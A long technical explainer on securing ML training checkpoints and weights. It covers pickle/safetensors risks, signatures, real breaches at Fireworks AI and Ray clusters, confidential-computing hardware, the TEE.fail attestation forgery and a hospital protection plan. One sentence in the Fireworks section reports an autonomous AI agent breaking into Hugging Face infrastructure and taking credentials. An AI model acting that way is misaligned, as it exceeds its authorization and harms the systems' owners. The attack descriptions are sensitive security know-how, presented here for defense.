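Converting to safetensors doesn't help if a program still loads the old pickle copy. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) advises developers to delete such copies and notes that the two files can also become inconsistent, for example when someone updates the weights in only one of them.

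Although the safetensors format is simple, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that the library accepted files with extra data appended. Such a file could also be valid in another format, so two programs could read it as two different models.

### Detecting altered weights

A safetensors file is still valid after someone alters its weights. An attacker could add a backdoor or ruin the model, and neither weights_only nor a pickle scanner would detect the change. In 2024, The Hacker News reported that HiddenLayer had found a way to hijack models submitted to Hugging Face's service for converting pickle files to safetensors. A user could have received a safetensors file with weights chosen by an attacker.

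A cryptographic hash can reveal such changes. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing even one weight changes the number, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same number. The training program calculates the hash when it saves the checkpoint, and the loading program calculates it again and compares the two.

The checkpoint's hash must be stored where an attacker can't change it. If it is in the same folder as the checkpoint, anyone who can write to that folder can replace both. Keeping the hash in a separate database with its own permissions prevents this. At 1 GB per second, hashing a 112 GB checkpoint takes just under two minutes, or about 14 seconds if eight machines each hash an eighth.

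A digital signature can safely stay beside the checkpoint file. The training program signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. An attacker who replaces the checkpoint can't produce a valid signature without the private key. Girnus and the CERT Coordination Center recommend signatures.

A few details determine whether this works:

- The signature has to cover every file in the checkpoint folder. In the DeepSpeed case, an attacker could have used the optimizer file even if the model file was intact.
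- The program has to verify the files before loading them, and nobody should be able to replace them in between.
- The signed data should include the run's name and the step number. Otherwise, an attacker could substitute an older checkpoint whose signature is still valid.
- The private key should be outside the training program, preferably in a separate signing service. An intruder who controls the program might still get the service to sign a bad checkpoint, but could not take the key away.

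A valid signature shows who signed the file and that it has not changed since, but not that the weights were good when the program saved them. Encryption alone doesn't replace a signature, because some encryption methods hide a file's contents without detecting changes.

### Pickle and safetensors in 2026

Public model sharing has largely moved away from pickle. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first includes older repositories, but they suggest that most new models use other formats. People still download pickle files widely. The most popular one in the newer study, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

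Safetensors is now the default format for models on Hugging Face. In April 2026, the project joined the PyTorch Foundation, and Hugging Face said it was working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch could save models in the format. Training checkpoints are moving to safetensors more slowly, since they hold more than arrays and usually stay inside one company, where engineers are more inclined to trust them.

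## Break-ins at training platforms: Fireworks AI and Ray

An attacker must reach the storage or machines that hold a checkpoint before they can read or replace it. In October 2026, intruders used stolen credentials to get into Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains openly published models for more than 10,000 customers. Since 2023, other attackers have taken over computers running Ray, software that spreads training across many machines, by sending commands to an interface that required no password.

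### Two intrusions at Fireworks

On October 6, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to the company's first bulletin, summarized in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the intruder had reached the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and customers had used them to store secrets such as API keys, which programs use as passwords for other services. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic.

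The second intrusion began on October 23, when attackers breached a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they went from there to Fireworks' development machines and ran what the company called "an unauthorized workload that led to additional customer data impact", as Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. The published accounts don't describe what the workload computed. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data (republished in Claims Journal as *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026).

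| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 6 | Fireworks finds the misuse of its credentials |
| October 7 | Attackers use stolen credentials to access Uber's data |
| October 9 | Fireworks publishes its first bulletin; Uber learns of the theft |
| October 23 | Attackers breach the cloud provider |
| October 24 | Attackers reach the development machines and run the workload |
| October 29 | Cursor, a customer, finds a malicious extension in its marketplace |
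| November 2 | Fireworks first notifies Notion, another customer |
| November 9 | Fireworks discloses wider losses from both intrusions |

The attackers accessed Uber's data a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse and two days before Uber heard of it. Fireworks has not said how they first got its credentials.

### What the attackers took

In its November 9 bulletin, Fireworks reported that the early October breach had affected account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as quoted by Claims Journal. News reports have changed this wording. For example, a Chinese summary by 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, refers to fragments of datasets and unfinished model weights, but the quoted bulletin does not mention fragments.

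"Incomplete" could mean that training had not finished or that the attackers got only some of the files. If training had not finished, the models were effectively checkpoints, and this would be a rare public case of checkpoint theft. A checkpoint from halfway through fine-tuning is a working model, usually somewhat worse than the final one. A model with missing files won't run, but a thief could replace them with files from the published model the customer had started from. Dai and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the early layers very little, so the result might work reasonably well.

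The reports also disagree about when attackers took the datasets. Claims Journal and David tie the theft to the early October breach, whereas Greig mentions the datasets after describing the October 24 intrusion. The second intrusion also affected customer data, so attackers may have taken datasets both times.

Fireworks found no impact on its Inference, Training SDK and Nexus products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026). 杨 writes that these products do not retain customers' data by default, so someone searching Fireworks' storage would have found little from them. Not retaining data would not protect what is in GPU memory during a job, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that the attackers tried to read it.

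Fireworks revoked credentials and tightened access to its networks and storage. It also suspended customers' own uploads and downloads of datasets for some services, and moved the training jobs of one product, Fireworks Lab, to an isolated environment.

### Consequences for Uber, Notion and Cursor

Uber lost personal data rather than anything from a training run. *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's Licenses via Vendor* (Delgado, 2026) describes images of driver's licenses and text extracted from them, including names, addresses and dates of birth. The data was in cloud storage that Uber had built for its provider's work, so it should not count among the datasets that Fireworks reported losing from customer accounts. Uber did not name the provider in its notices, but a spokesperson named Fireworks in a statement that Bot Mutiny quotes.

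Uber's cloud security team, which oversaw this storage, received no alert because the attackers logged in with valid credentials. Uber said the credentials did not give access to its other systems.

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, lost transcripts of conversations with its AI assistant that it had sent to Fireworks for classification. The classification was part of a feature that showed customers how they used AI. The theft affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from. The transcripts still contained what people had typed, and Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into a conversation.

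Such a key did serious damage at Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool and used Fireworks for training and inference. In Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the company traces the attack to an access key it had issued to Fireworks. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The key opened a storage folder of traces, which are records of what Cursor's coding agent had seen and done. Most dated from 2025.
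2. Some traces contained API credentials that Cursor had failed to remove.
3. The attackers used these credentials to enter more of Cursor's systems and stole data from several software services.
4. With a stolen marketplace credential, they distributed two malicious versions of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The extension could give them lasting remote access to a user's computer.

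Up to 5,000 users may have received the extension, which was available for about 11 hours. Fewer than 0.05% of Cursor's users had traces in the exposed data, and fewer than 0.01% of customers had credentials in it. The Fireworks key was read-only, so the attackers could not have used it to alter the traces, but they gained further access by using credentials contained in the text. A training dataset made from such records would carry the same risk, as would the token buffer that some programs save in their checkpoints.

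David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses. Each customer blames Fireworks, and the dates are consistent with a single intrusion, but more than one group could have used the stolen keys.

### Why Ray ran commands without a password

Ray connects a group of machines, called a cluster, so that a Python program can use all their processors and GPUs. A researcher submits a job through a web interface on the cluster's main machine, and Ray runs the command included in the job, such as one that starts a training script. For years the interface had no login, so anyone who could connect to it could run any command on the cluster without stealing a credential.

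Security researchers reported the missing login in 2023. It received the number CVE-2023-48022 and a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, but Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that it was a vulnerability. Anyscale argued that Ray is meant to run users' code, and that operators should keep a cluster inside a network where they trust everyone, so that strangers can't reach the job interface.

The argument is sound for a cluster on a well-isolated network. A login would not limit what legitimate users can do, because they need to run arbitrary code. But without a login, one wrong firewall rule opens the whole cluster to the internet, and a login would have stopped most strangers who found an exposed cluster. Some security scanners also leave out disputed vulnerabilities, so a company could scan its systems and receive no warning.

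An attacker's job runs with the permissions of the Ray process. It can typically read the cluster's environment variables and the storage folders that training jobs use, including their checkpoints, and it can start programs on the GPUs. None of this requires GPUBreach or a malicious checkpoint file.

In Ray 2.52, released in late 2025, Anyscale added token authentication, which requires a secret value with each request. Operators had to turn it on, so installing the update alone still left a cluster without a login.

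### Exposed and compromised servers

In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been using the open interface since at least September 2023, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. Oligo found thousands of exposed Ray servers, which outsiders could reach over the internet, and hundreds of compromised clusters. A server counts as compromised only if there is evidence of an attacker's activity on it, such as a cryptocurrency-mining program or a connection back to the attacker's computer.

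Many of the compromised clusters were mining cryptocurrency. Attackers could also read database passwords, private keys for remote logins, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face and Slack. Based on the attackers' access, Oligo warned that they could have stolen models or tampered with them during training. Such access is weaker evidence of theft or tampering than a copied checkpoint or an altered weight would be.

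Oligo described a second campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, in November 2025. The attackers hosted their scripts on GitLab, then on GitHub after GitLab removed them. The scripts submitted jobs to open Ray clusters, installed mining software and used the captured machines to look for more victims. To avoid attention, the attackers limited the software to about 60% of processor capacity and gave it names resembling those of ordinary system programs. They also opened remote command sessions that could have let them copy models, datasets and source code stored on a cluster.

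Oligo's figure of more than 230,000 Ray servers for this campaign is a count of exposed servers, so reports that present it as the number of hijacked clusters are wrong. It may also overstate exposure, because internet scans can count one machine at several addresses and can include decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. The figure still shows that the possible targets had multiplied since 2024, when Oligo counted thousands, and that operators had left the interface open despite the earlier warnings.

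### Reaching Ray through a web browser

A developer who runs Ray on a laptop usually lets it accept connections only from the laptop itself. That stops the ShadowRay attack, which needs a server open to the internet. A newer flaw, CVE-2025-62593, lets an attacker get around this precaution through the developer's browser.

The attack uses a technique called DNS rebinding. Browsers normally restrict how a web page communicates with other addresses, but they identify a site by its domain name. The attacker first serves a page from a domain they own, then changes the domain's record so that the same name leads to the visitor's computer. The browser then treats the local Ray server as part of the attacker's site and lets the page send it requests.

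Ray tried to block such requests by rejecting any whose User-Agent header, a line in which a browser identifies itself, began with "Mozilla", as browsers' headers normally do. But Firefox and Safari let a page's script change that header, so the attacker's page could remove the word and submit a job to Ray. The developer only had to visit a malicious page, or a legitimate one showing a malicious advertisement.

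Ray 2.52 fixed the flaw, but attackers were exploiting it in 2026 against people who had not updated. A developer's laptop rarely holds a full checkpoint of a large model, but it often has credentials for the cluster or storage that holds one.

### Why attackers took computing power

Fireworks attributed the attacks to a group that sells stolen access to language models, a business known as LLMjacking, which leaves the victim to pay for the buyer's use. Greig cites investigators at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant who saw fraudulent charges exceed $100,000 in one day and reach $1 million in total at some organizations. The attribution is Fireworks' own, and Claims Journal reports it only for the early October breach, but it fits a wider pattern. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes hackers collecting AI access tokens from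 several companies.

A thief can use or resell computing power and model access immediately. To profit from a stolen checkpoint, the thief needs a buyer who wants that particular model, or someone who can search it for training data. The thieves who took datasets from Fireworks may also have been after computing power or model access, since datasets can contain credentials, as Cursor's traces did.

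In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. Tampering would have been far more serious, because many people load models directly from the site.

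None of these disclosures describes anyone recovering text from hidden states, gradients or weights. The attackers could already read the transcripts, traces and datasets, which was easier. Inverting a model makes sense mainly for someone who has its weights but cannot get the data.

Checkpoint theft is probably underreported, because victims notice stolen computing power more easily. Mining slows a cluster down, and LLMjacking shows up on a bill. Copying a 112 GB checkpoint over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 15 minutes and leaves the original unchanged. The only trace may be an entry in a storage log, if the company keeps one. Where evaluation tasks read checkpoints all day, as at ByteDance, an attacker's read with a valid credential would be hard to spot.

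## Encrypting memory and checkpoints in hardware

A hospital that wants to train a model on patient notes may have to rent the machines. File encryption alone would not keep the notes from the machines' operator, because the training program has to decrypt them. Confidential computing moves the decryption into hardware whose contents the operator should not be able to read.

*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes a design of this kind that covers checkpoints as well as memory. The IPU is an AI chip made by Graphcore. The version in the paper has 1,472 small cores and about 900 MB of memory, all on the chip.

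### From encrypted data to an encrypted checkpoint

In this design, the server around the chip (the host) stores and delivers files but never receives the keys to them. A separate security controller on the chip's circuit board manages the keys. Training works like this:

1. The model's developer compiles the training program on a trusted computer and encrypts it together with the starting weights. Each data provider encrypts its own dataset. They upload everything to the host.
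2. The host asks for a protected session. The controller cuts off the host's access to the chip's memory and erases that memory. It then signs an attestation, a statement of which chip, settings and training job are about to run.
3. Each party checks the attestation. If it is satisfied, it sends its data key and a secret random number, encrypted so that only the controller can open them.
4. The controller loads the keys into encryption engines that sit between the cores and the connection to the host. The engines decrypt each batch as it enters the chip.
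5. The cores train on readable data in on-chip memory.
6. When the program saves a checkpoint, the engines encrypt the weights on their way out. The host stores a file it cannot read.
7. After a crash, the parties check a new attestation and approve the restart, and the engines decrypt the checkpoint as the chip reads it back.

The parties can go offline between steps 4 and 7. But a run that fails every few hours, as Meta's training of Llama 3 405B did, would need an automated service to approve the restarts.

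### How the chip detects a swapped checkpoint

The engines encrypt a checkpoint in frames of at most 1,024 bytes. A frame starts with a 16-byte identifier and ends with a 16-byte authentication tag, which leaves up to 992 bytes for weights. The 16-bit weights of Llama 3 8B would fill about 16 million frames of that size. The encryption method, AES-GCM, computes the tag from the key, the identifier and the encrypted contents.

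A checkpoint frame's identifier records the epoch, checkpoint number, chip, core and frame position. Here, "epoch" means the number of times the run has resumed, not the usual single pass over the training data.

Suppose a run resumes from checkpoint 7 of epoch 2. Core 311 knows which identifier its next frame should have, and a dishonest host might try the following:

| What the host does | Result |
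|---|---|
| Changes an encrypted weight | The tag no longer matches, so the engine reports an error |
| Delivers core 312's frame instead | The tag is valid, but core 311 finds the wrong core number and raises an alarm |
| Delivers the same frame from checkpoint 6 | The tag is valid, but the checkpoint number is wrong |
| Rewrites the identifier on that old frame | The tag no longer matches, because it depends on the identifier |
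| Delivers a frame from epoch 1 | The tag does not match, because epoch 1 used a different key |
| Asks to resume from checkpoint 6 and delivers all of it | The chip accepts it if the parties approve |

The last row is a gap in the protection. The attestation includes the checkpoint's number, so a party could refuse a checkpoint it knows to be old, but the host could hide that checkpoint 7 exists. Vaswani and colleagues leave this problem out of scope because solving it would require trusted storage that records the latest number.

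The controller derives each epoch's key from the parties' secret random numbers:

saving key = KDF(this run's numbers)

loading key = KDF(the earlier run's numbers)

A key derivation function (KDF) is a standard way of turning secrets into a key. The controller needs every party's old number to open an old checkpoint, so no party can resume the run alone. The new key is unpredictable if at least one honest party contributes a fresh random number.

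Each resumed run needs a new key, even though the identifier already includes the epoch. A dishonest host could resume from checkpoint 7 twice. Both runs would count as epoch 3 and give their frames the same identifiers, but the weights would differ. AES-GCM is unsafe if two different frames share both a key and an identifier, because anyone who compares the encrypted frames can learn how their contents differ.

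### The Graphcore prototype's speed and gaps

Vaswani and colleagues trained three image classifiers with and without protection. The largest, ResNet-110, took 1,123 seconds with protection and 1,089 without, an overhead of 3%. For the smallest, the overhead was 58%, nearly all of it from loading keys into the engines. Loading the keys takes a mostly fixed amount of time, so it would matter little in a run lasting days.

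The researchers ran the design on a non-production development board with one active chip, and wrote that significant work remained before production. The prototype did not yet implement secure resumption, so they did not test the checks in the table on a restarted run.

Large models would also need many chips. The embedding table of Llama 3 8B alone takes 1.05 GB, more than one chip's memory, and the full 128 GB of training state would need more than 140 chips. The prototype did not encrypt the links between chips, so someone with physical access could have read or altered the data sent over them.

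### What an Nvidia GPU encrypts

Nvidia has offered confidential computing since its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and still offers it in the newer Blackwell generation. Unlike Graphcore's design, Nvidia's needs a processor (CPU) with its own protected mode. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV as the options. The training program runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the host's administrator cannot obtain. An administrator who made a memory image of the kind AI Psychiatry uses would get only encrypted data from this machine.

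The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly, so the driver encrypts each batch again with a key it shares with the GPU and puts the result in a staging buffer in ordinary host memory. The GPU fetches the encrypted batch and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Weights and checkpoints leave the GPU by the same route in reverse.

The H100 does not encrypt the contents of its own memory. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that code and data must be readable there while the GPU works on them. A firewall on the GPU blocks the host from the protected region and from most control registers. When the researchers tried to read an H100's entire register space from outside, 99.78% of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned zero. Another 1,042 returned a value, and Nvidia has not published what most of these registers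 do.

The memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, so a physical attacker would have to open the package and would probably destroy it. Someone who breaks into the virtual machine does not need to open the package, because the GPU trusts that machine.

Whether newer GPUs encrypt their memory depends on the model. Nvidia says in its release notes that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell encrypts traffic to and from its external memory chips. *Confidential LLM Inference* says that the B100 does the same for its built-in memory, but the evidence for data-center Blackwell GPUs is inconsistent. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes data as encrypted in the B200's memory, but its list of encrypted paths does not include that memory.

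Gu and colleagues also looked for leaks in the staging buffers of an H100. The driver encrypted the contents of its commands but left the headers readable, and the time a large transfer took depended on its size. An administrator could follow some of the GPU's activity and perhaps make it repeat or skip commands. The researchers found no leak of weights or training text, but they could not fully check for one because most of this data passes through Nvidia's closed-source CUDA software.

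The protected mode also reduces memory residue. When the driver frees GPU memory, a security processor on the GPU overwrites it with zeros. This does not clear the freed blocks that PyTorch keeps for reuse.

### Joining several GPUs

GPUs in one server exchange gradients over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. With H100s, a customer can put eight GPUs and the four switches between them into one confidential virtual machine. Nvidia removed NVLink encryption from this setup to make it faster. Someone who tapped these links could collect gradients and try attacks that recover text from them.

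The B200 and B300 encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a single protected area spanning 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs for the company's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72.

Training across many servers is harder. Asad and Grunseid report that the protected mode blocks the usual direct path between a network card and GPU memory, so gradients for another server have to pass through the CPU, where encryption is slower. A newer standard, TDISP, would let the GPU read and write the virtual machine's memory directly over an encrypted link. Linux gained initial support for parts of this in February 2026, but Gu and colleagues note that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still used staging buffers with Nvidia's version 590 driver.

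### What attestation proves

Before handing over a decryption key, the customer needs evidence that the protection is on. Nvidia builds a secret key into each GPU during manufacturing. The GPU uses it to certify a second key, which signs a report containing 64 measurement records, mostly hashes of the GPU's firmware and settings. The customer's verification program checks that Nvidia's certificates lead to the second key and that none has been revoked, then compares the measurements with values Nvidia has published. A separate report from the CPU covers the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch.

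Together, the two reports should show that a genuine Nvidia GPU is running approved firmware in protected mode, and that the virtual machine started with the expected software. They do not show that this software is free of flaws or handles the data properly. Nvidia says the check typically happens once, at startup, so it may not reveal a later break-in.

### The cost of encrypted training

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, measured training on eight B200 GPUs in one server:

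| Model and number format | Unprotected | Protected | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion weights, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. In all three cases, the extra time came from encrypting traffic between GPUs, and the calculations were as fast as before. Encrypting the training text adds almost no time because token IDs take up little space.

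An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reported far worse slowdowns. Training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. Nvidia had not released the drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so the researchers imitated the encryption with their own software.

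Their breakdown shows why frequent small transfers slow training so much. Each time n GPUs combine a piece of the gradient, every GPU performs 4(n − 1) encryption or decryption operations. For GPT-2 XL, the GPUs combined the gradient in 142 pieces, so each GPU performed 4 × 3 × 142 = 1,704 operations per training step. Using fewer, larger pieces reduced the slowdown to about 3 times. The B200 measurements are a better guide to current hardware because they used Nvidia's own encryption.

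Inference usually loses less speed. Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of 1% to 3% for well-configured language-model servers, but 34% to 39% for one whose software had not been adapted. Nvidia measured losses of 1.0% to 7.5% on its own B300. These figures are unsuitable for estimating the overhead of training, which exchanges much more data between GPUs.

### Checkpoints still need their own encryption

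Nvidia's protected mode covers data in use but has no equivalent of Graphcore's checkpoint format. If the training program writes an ordinary .pth file to the operator's storage, the operator can read the weights and replace the file. The program has to encrypt the checkpoint inside the virtual machine before writing it, and it needs a way to detect old or altered files when it loads one.

The key also has to survive a crash, because if it exists only in the virtual machine's memory, nobody can decrypt the checkpoint after that machine stops. The customer can keep the key in an outside key service that releases it only to a replacement machine with a valid attestation. The service could also record the number of the latest checkpoint, so that the replacement machine could detect an older checkpoint put in its place, a protection missing from Graphcore's design.

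Saving a checkpoint also takes longer with encryption. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second on the encrypted link between CPU and GPU in one test and 3.5 GB per second in another, compared with about 52 GB per second without protection. At these speeds, eight GPUs each copying an eighth of a 112 GB checkpoint would take between 1.4 and 4 seconds instead of 0.3. That delay is small for a run that saves every hour, but systems such as SlideDP, which pass layers through the GPU during every step, would slow down much more.

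Hardware encryption also cannot stop a program from leaking data it can read. Code in a malicious pickle checkpoint would still run inside the virtual machine and could send the weights and training text out over the network. Attestation might not detect this code, because the program might load the file after the check. The customer still has to control what the program loads and where it can connect.

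### TEE.fail: forging the proof

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the CPU side of this protection. It uses a device that records the traffic between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attacker needs physical access to the server, which a dishonest operator has.

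The CPU encrypts everything it sends to memory, but the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Suppose 0 at some address always appears as 7A and 1 as C3. An attacker who works out these two pairs can from then on tell whether that address holds 0 or 1, without the encryption key. Intel (2025) describes this attack as building a dictionary that translates encrypted values into readable ones.

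The researchers used such patterns to extract secret keys from machines running Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. These included attestation-signing keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. With such a key, an operator can run a virtual machine without protection and sign a report saying it is protected. The researchers showed that this also defeats Nvidia's confidential computing, because an AI program can pass the check while running outside the protected area.

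A hospital that relied on the forged report would release its data key to an unprotected machine. The machine's operator could then read the patient notes and copy the weights without breaking the GPU's encryption. Updating the hospital's software would not help, because the report's signature is valid.

Neither AMD nor Intel promised a fix. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel said the research did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. Confidential computing therefore protects better against a remote intruder or administrator than against an operator who can open the server. A customer who rents Nvidia GPUs in 2026 still has to trust the data center's physical security.

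Graphcore's design would have avoided this attack because it keeps decrypted data in memory on the chip and does not depend on a protected CPU. But in its prototype, the keys traveled from the security controller to the chip over wires on the circuit board, where an attacker could have intercepted them.

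## A protection plan for one training run

In this invented case, a European hospital group wants a model that drafts discharge letters. The group fine-tunes Llama 3 8B on 3 million patient notes, about 1.5 billion tokens, using a rented server with eight GPUs. The run takes 24 hours and saves a full checkpoint of about 112 GB every hour. The group wants to use the model in its own hospitals and, if the law allows, publish the weights.

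### Before the run: listing every copy

The engineers start by listing where the notes and the model will exist, because they can't protect or delete a copy they have forgotten.

| What | Where | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Notes as text | Hospital storage, the server's disk and page cache | 6 GB |
| Notes as token IDs | The server's disk and host memory | 6 GB |
| Weights, gradients and optimizer state | GPU memory | 128 GB |
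| Token embeddings and hidden states | GPU memory | A few GB per batch |
| Copy for background saving | Host memory | 112 GB |
| 24 full checkpoints | Cloud storage | 2,688 GB |
| 4 weights-only copies for evaluation | Cloud storage | 64 GB |
| Swap, crash dumps and logs | The server's disk, outside services | Unknown |
| Passwords and access keys | Host memory, settings files | A few KB |

If the storage service backs up the checkpoints, they take up another 2.7 TB.

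The engineers then replace names, addresses and patient numbers in the notes with invented ones. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends such masking where possible. Masking reduces what any attacker could learn, but automatic tools miss some names, and the combination of a rare disease and a small village can still identify a patient.

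The group rents the whole server, so no other customer's program runs on its GPUs or host. This prevents co-tenants from using GPUBreach or looking for data left in memory. It doesn't protect against the provider's administrators or malicious code in a software package that the training script downloads. Confidential computing would help against a remote administrator, but not reliably against one who can physically open the server.

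### Separating the right to write from the right to read

Few people or programs need both read and write access to checkpoints. Write access may let someone run code on the server, and read access lets them copy the model.

| Role | Write | Read | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training program | New files only | Latest checkpoint, after a crash | No |
| Evaluation program | No | Weights-only copies | No |
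| Storage administrator | No | Encrypted files, without the key | After the run |
| Two release engineers together | Release file | Final checkpoint | No |

"New files only" means the storage service refuses to overwrite an existing checkpoint. An intruder in the training program could still save a bad checkpoint at hour 13, but could not replace the good one from hour 12.

A thief with the evaluation program's password could copy the weights but couldn't plant a malicious file. These roles don't protect against someone who steals the training program's credentials, because the storage service would give the thief the same access as the training program.

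The release engineers have to act together so that one dishonest employee can't take the model. Anthropic also requires two people to authorize access to its model weights. Under plans it published in October 2024, employees would get access only temporarily, and would have to give a reason and confirm the request with a hardware device (Anthropic, 2026). This precaution would also suit a hospital.

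### A key for this run only

Cloud storage services usually offer to encrypt the files they store. This protects the files if someone steals a disk, but the service decrypts them for anyone who logs in to an account with read permission, including a thief with a leaked password. The hospital's training program therefore encrypts each checkpoint before uploading it.

The engineers create a run key in a key service outside the rented server. Each hour, the following happens:

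1. The training program generates a new random key, the file key, and encrypts the checkpoint with it.
2. It sends the file key to the key service, which encrypts it with the run key and returns the result.
3. The program uploads the encrypted checkpoint together with the encrypted file key, then erases the readable file key from memory.
4. After a crash, an engineer approves the restart, and the key service decrypts the file key of the latest checkpoint only.

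If the whole run used one key, an administrator who copied host memory in hour 20 might be able to open all the earlier checkpoints. This method limits the keys in that copy to at most the newest file key, but the administrator can still take the live weights from memory. The method stops someone who can read storage but has no access to the key service.

The NSA recommends AES-256, a standard encryption method. At 2 GB per second, encrypting 112 GB takes 56 seconds, and the program can do it while training continues.

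Approving restarts by hand is practical for a run of this size. At the per-GPU failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, an eight-GPU server would fail about once every 233 days. Software errors will probably cause more frequent crashes, but an on-call engineer could handle them.

### During the run: debuggers, logs and crash dumps

A debugger can read everything in the training program's memory, so the engineers turn off debugging on the server and allow exceptions for an hour at a time if a second engineer agrees. This stops a curious colleague with an ordinary account, but not someone with root access, who can turn debugging back on.

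Performance profilers mostly record times and array sizes, which are less sensitive than patient notes. The greater danger comes from programmers, who often print a few training examples to check the data or send sample answers to an outside service that draws progress charts. Patient notes would then be in a log that many people can open. The hospital's engineers use invented notes for these samples, which protects the real notes from anyone who reads the logs but not from someone who reads the dataset itself.

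They also turn off swap and automatic crash dumps. If they can't explain a failure without a dump, they write one to an encrypted folder and delete it within a week. This keeps memory contents out of shared folders and bug reports, though an administrator can still copy memory directly.

The storage service logs every read and sends the log to a separate account, where the training program can't change it. The engineers expect the evaluation program to read four weights-only files, and they expect nobody to read a full checkpoint unless the run crashes. Any other read triggers an alarm.

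A fake checkpoint can make the alarm more reliable, because no legitimate program needs to open it. Anthropic's 2024 plans included fake model weights for this purpose. The hospital can use a log or a decoy to learn that someone has read the file, but not to prevent the theft.

### How much time a traffic limit gains

At 1 gigabit per second, a thief can copy the weights out in about two minutes, long before anyone reacts to an alarm. The engineers therefore limit outgoing traffic from the server to 1 megabyte per second, so copying the weights takes 125 times as long.

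| Data | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | 112 GB | 15 minutes | 31 hours |
| 16-bit weights | 16 GB | 2 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 4 GB | 32 seconds | 1.1 hours |
| All the notes as text | 6 GB | 48 seconds | 1.7 hours |
| One patient's 50 notes | 100 KB | Under a millisecond | 0.1 seconds |

The extra time helps only if someone notices the transfer and stops it. If an engineer cuts the connection after an hour, the thief has 3.6 GB, which is 3% of a full checkpoint or 23% of the 16-bit weights, but 60% of the notes. If the thief compressed the notes first, all of them would be out by then.

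The limit therefore protects a large model much better than it protects text. Copying a model with a trillion 16-bit weights (2 TB) at 1 megabyte per second would take 23 days, while an attacker could copy the hospital's much smaller model overnight. Anthropic uses such limits for its own models and described its first version as preliminary. It expects to reach rates low enough to make stealing weights undetected very difficult, even for an attacker who has otherwise deeply penetrated its systems.

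The limit needs an exception for checkpoints, because uploading 112 GB every hour takes an average of 31 megabytes per second. An attacker could use this exception by opening an account with the same cloud company and sending stolen data there. The firewall rule should therefore allow fast uploads only to the hospital's own storage folder.

Someone with a stolen storage password can download files without going through the server. The engineers set the storage service to accept reads only from the server and the hospital's network, and they limit download speed for everything except the training program.

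### After the run: a file to release

The final checkpoint contains much more than the hospital wants to publish. The two release engineers decrypt it on a hospital computer and copy the model's 291 weight arrays into a new 16 GB safetensors file. They work from a list of arrays to include, because if they instead deleted unwanted items from the full checkpoint, anything they overlooked would be released. They then check the new file's header for folder names and other text, and sign the file.

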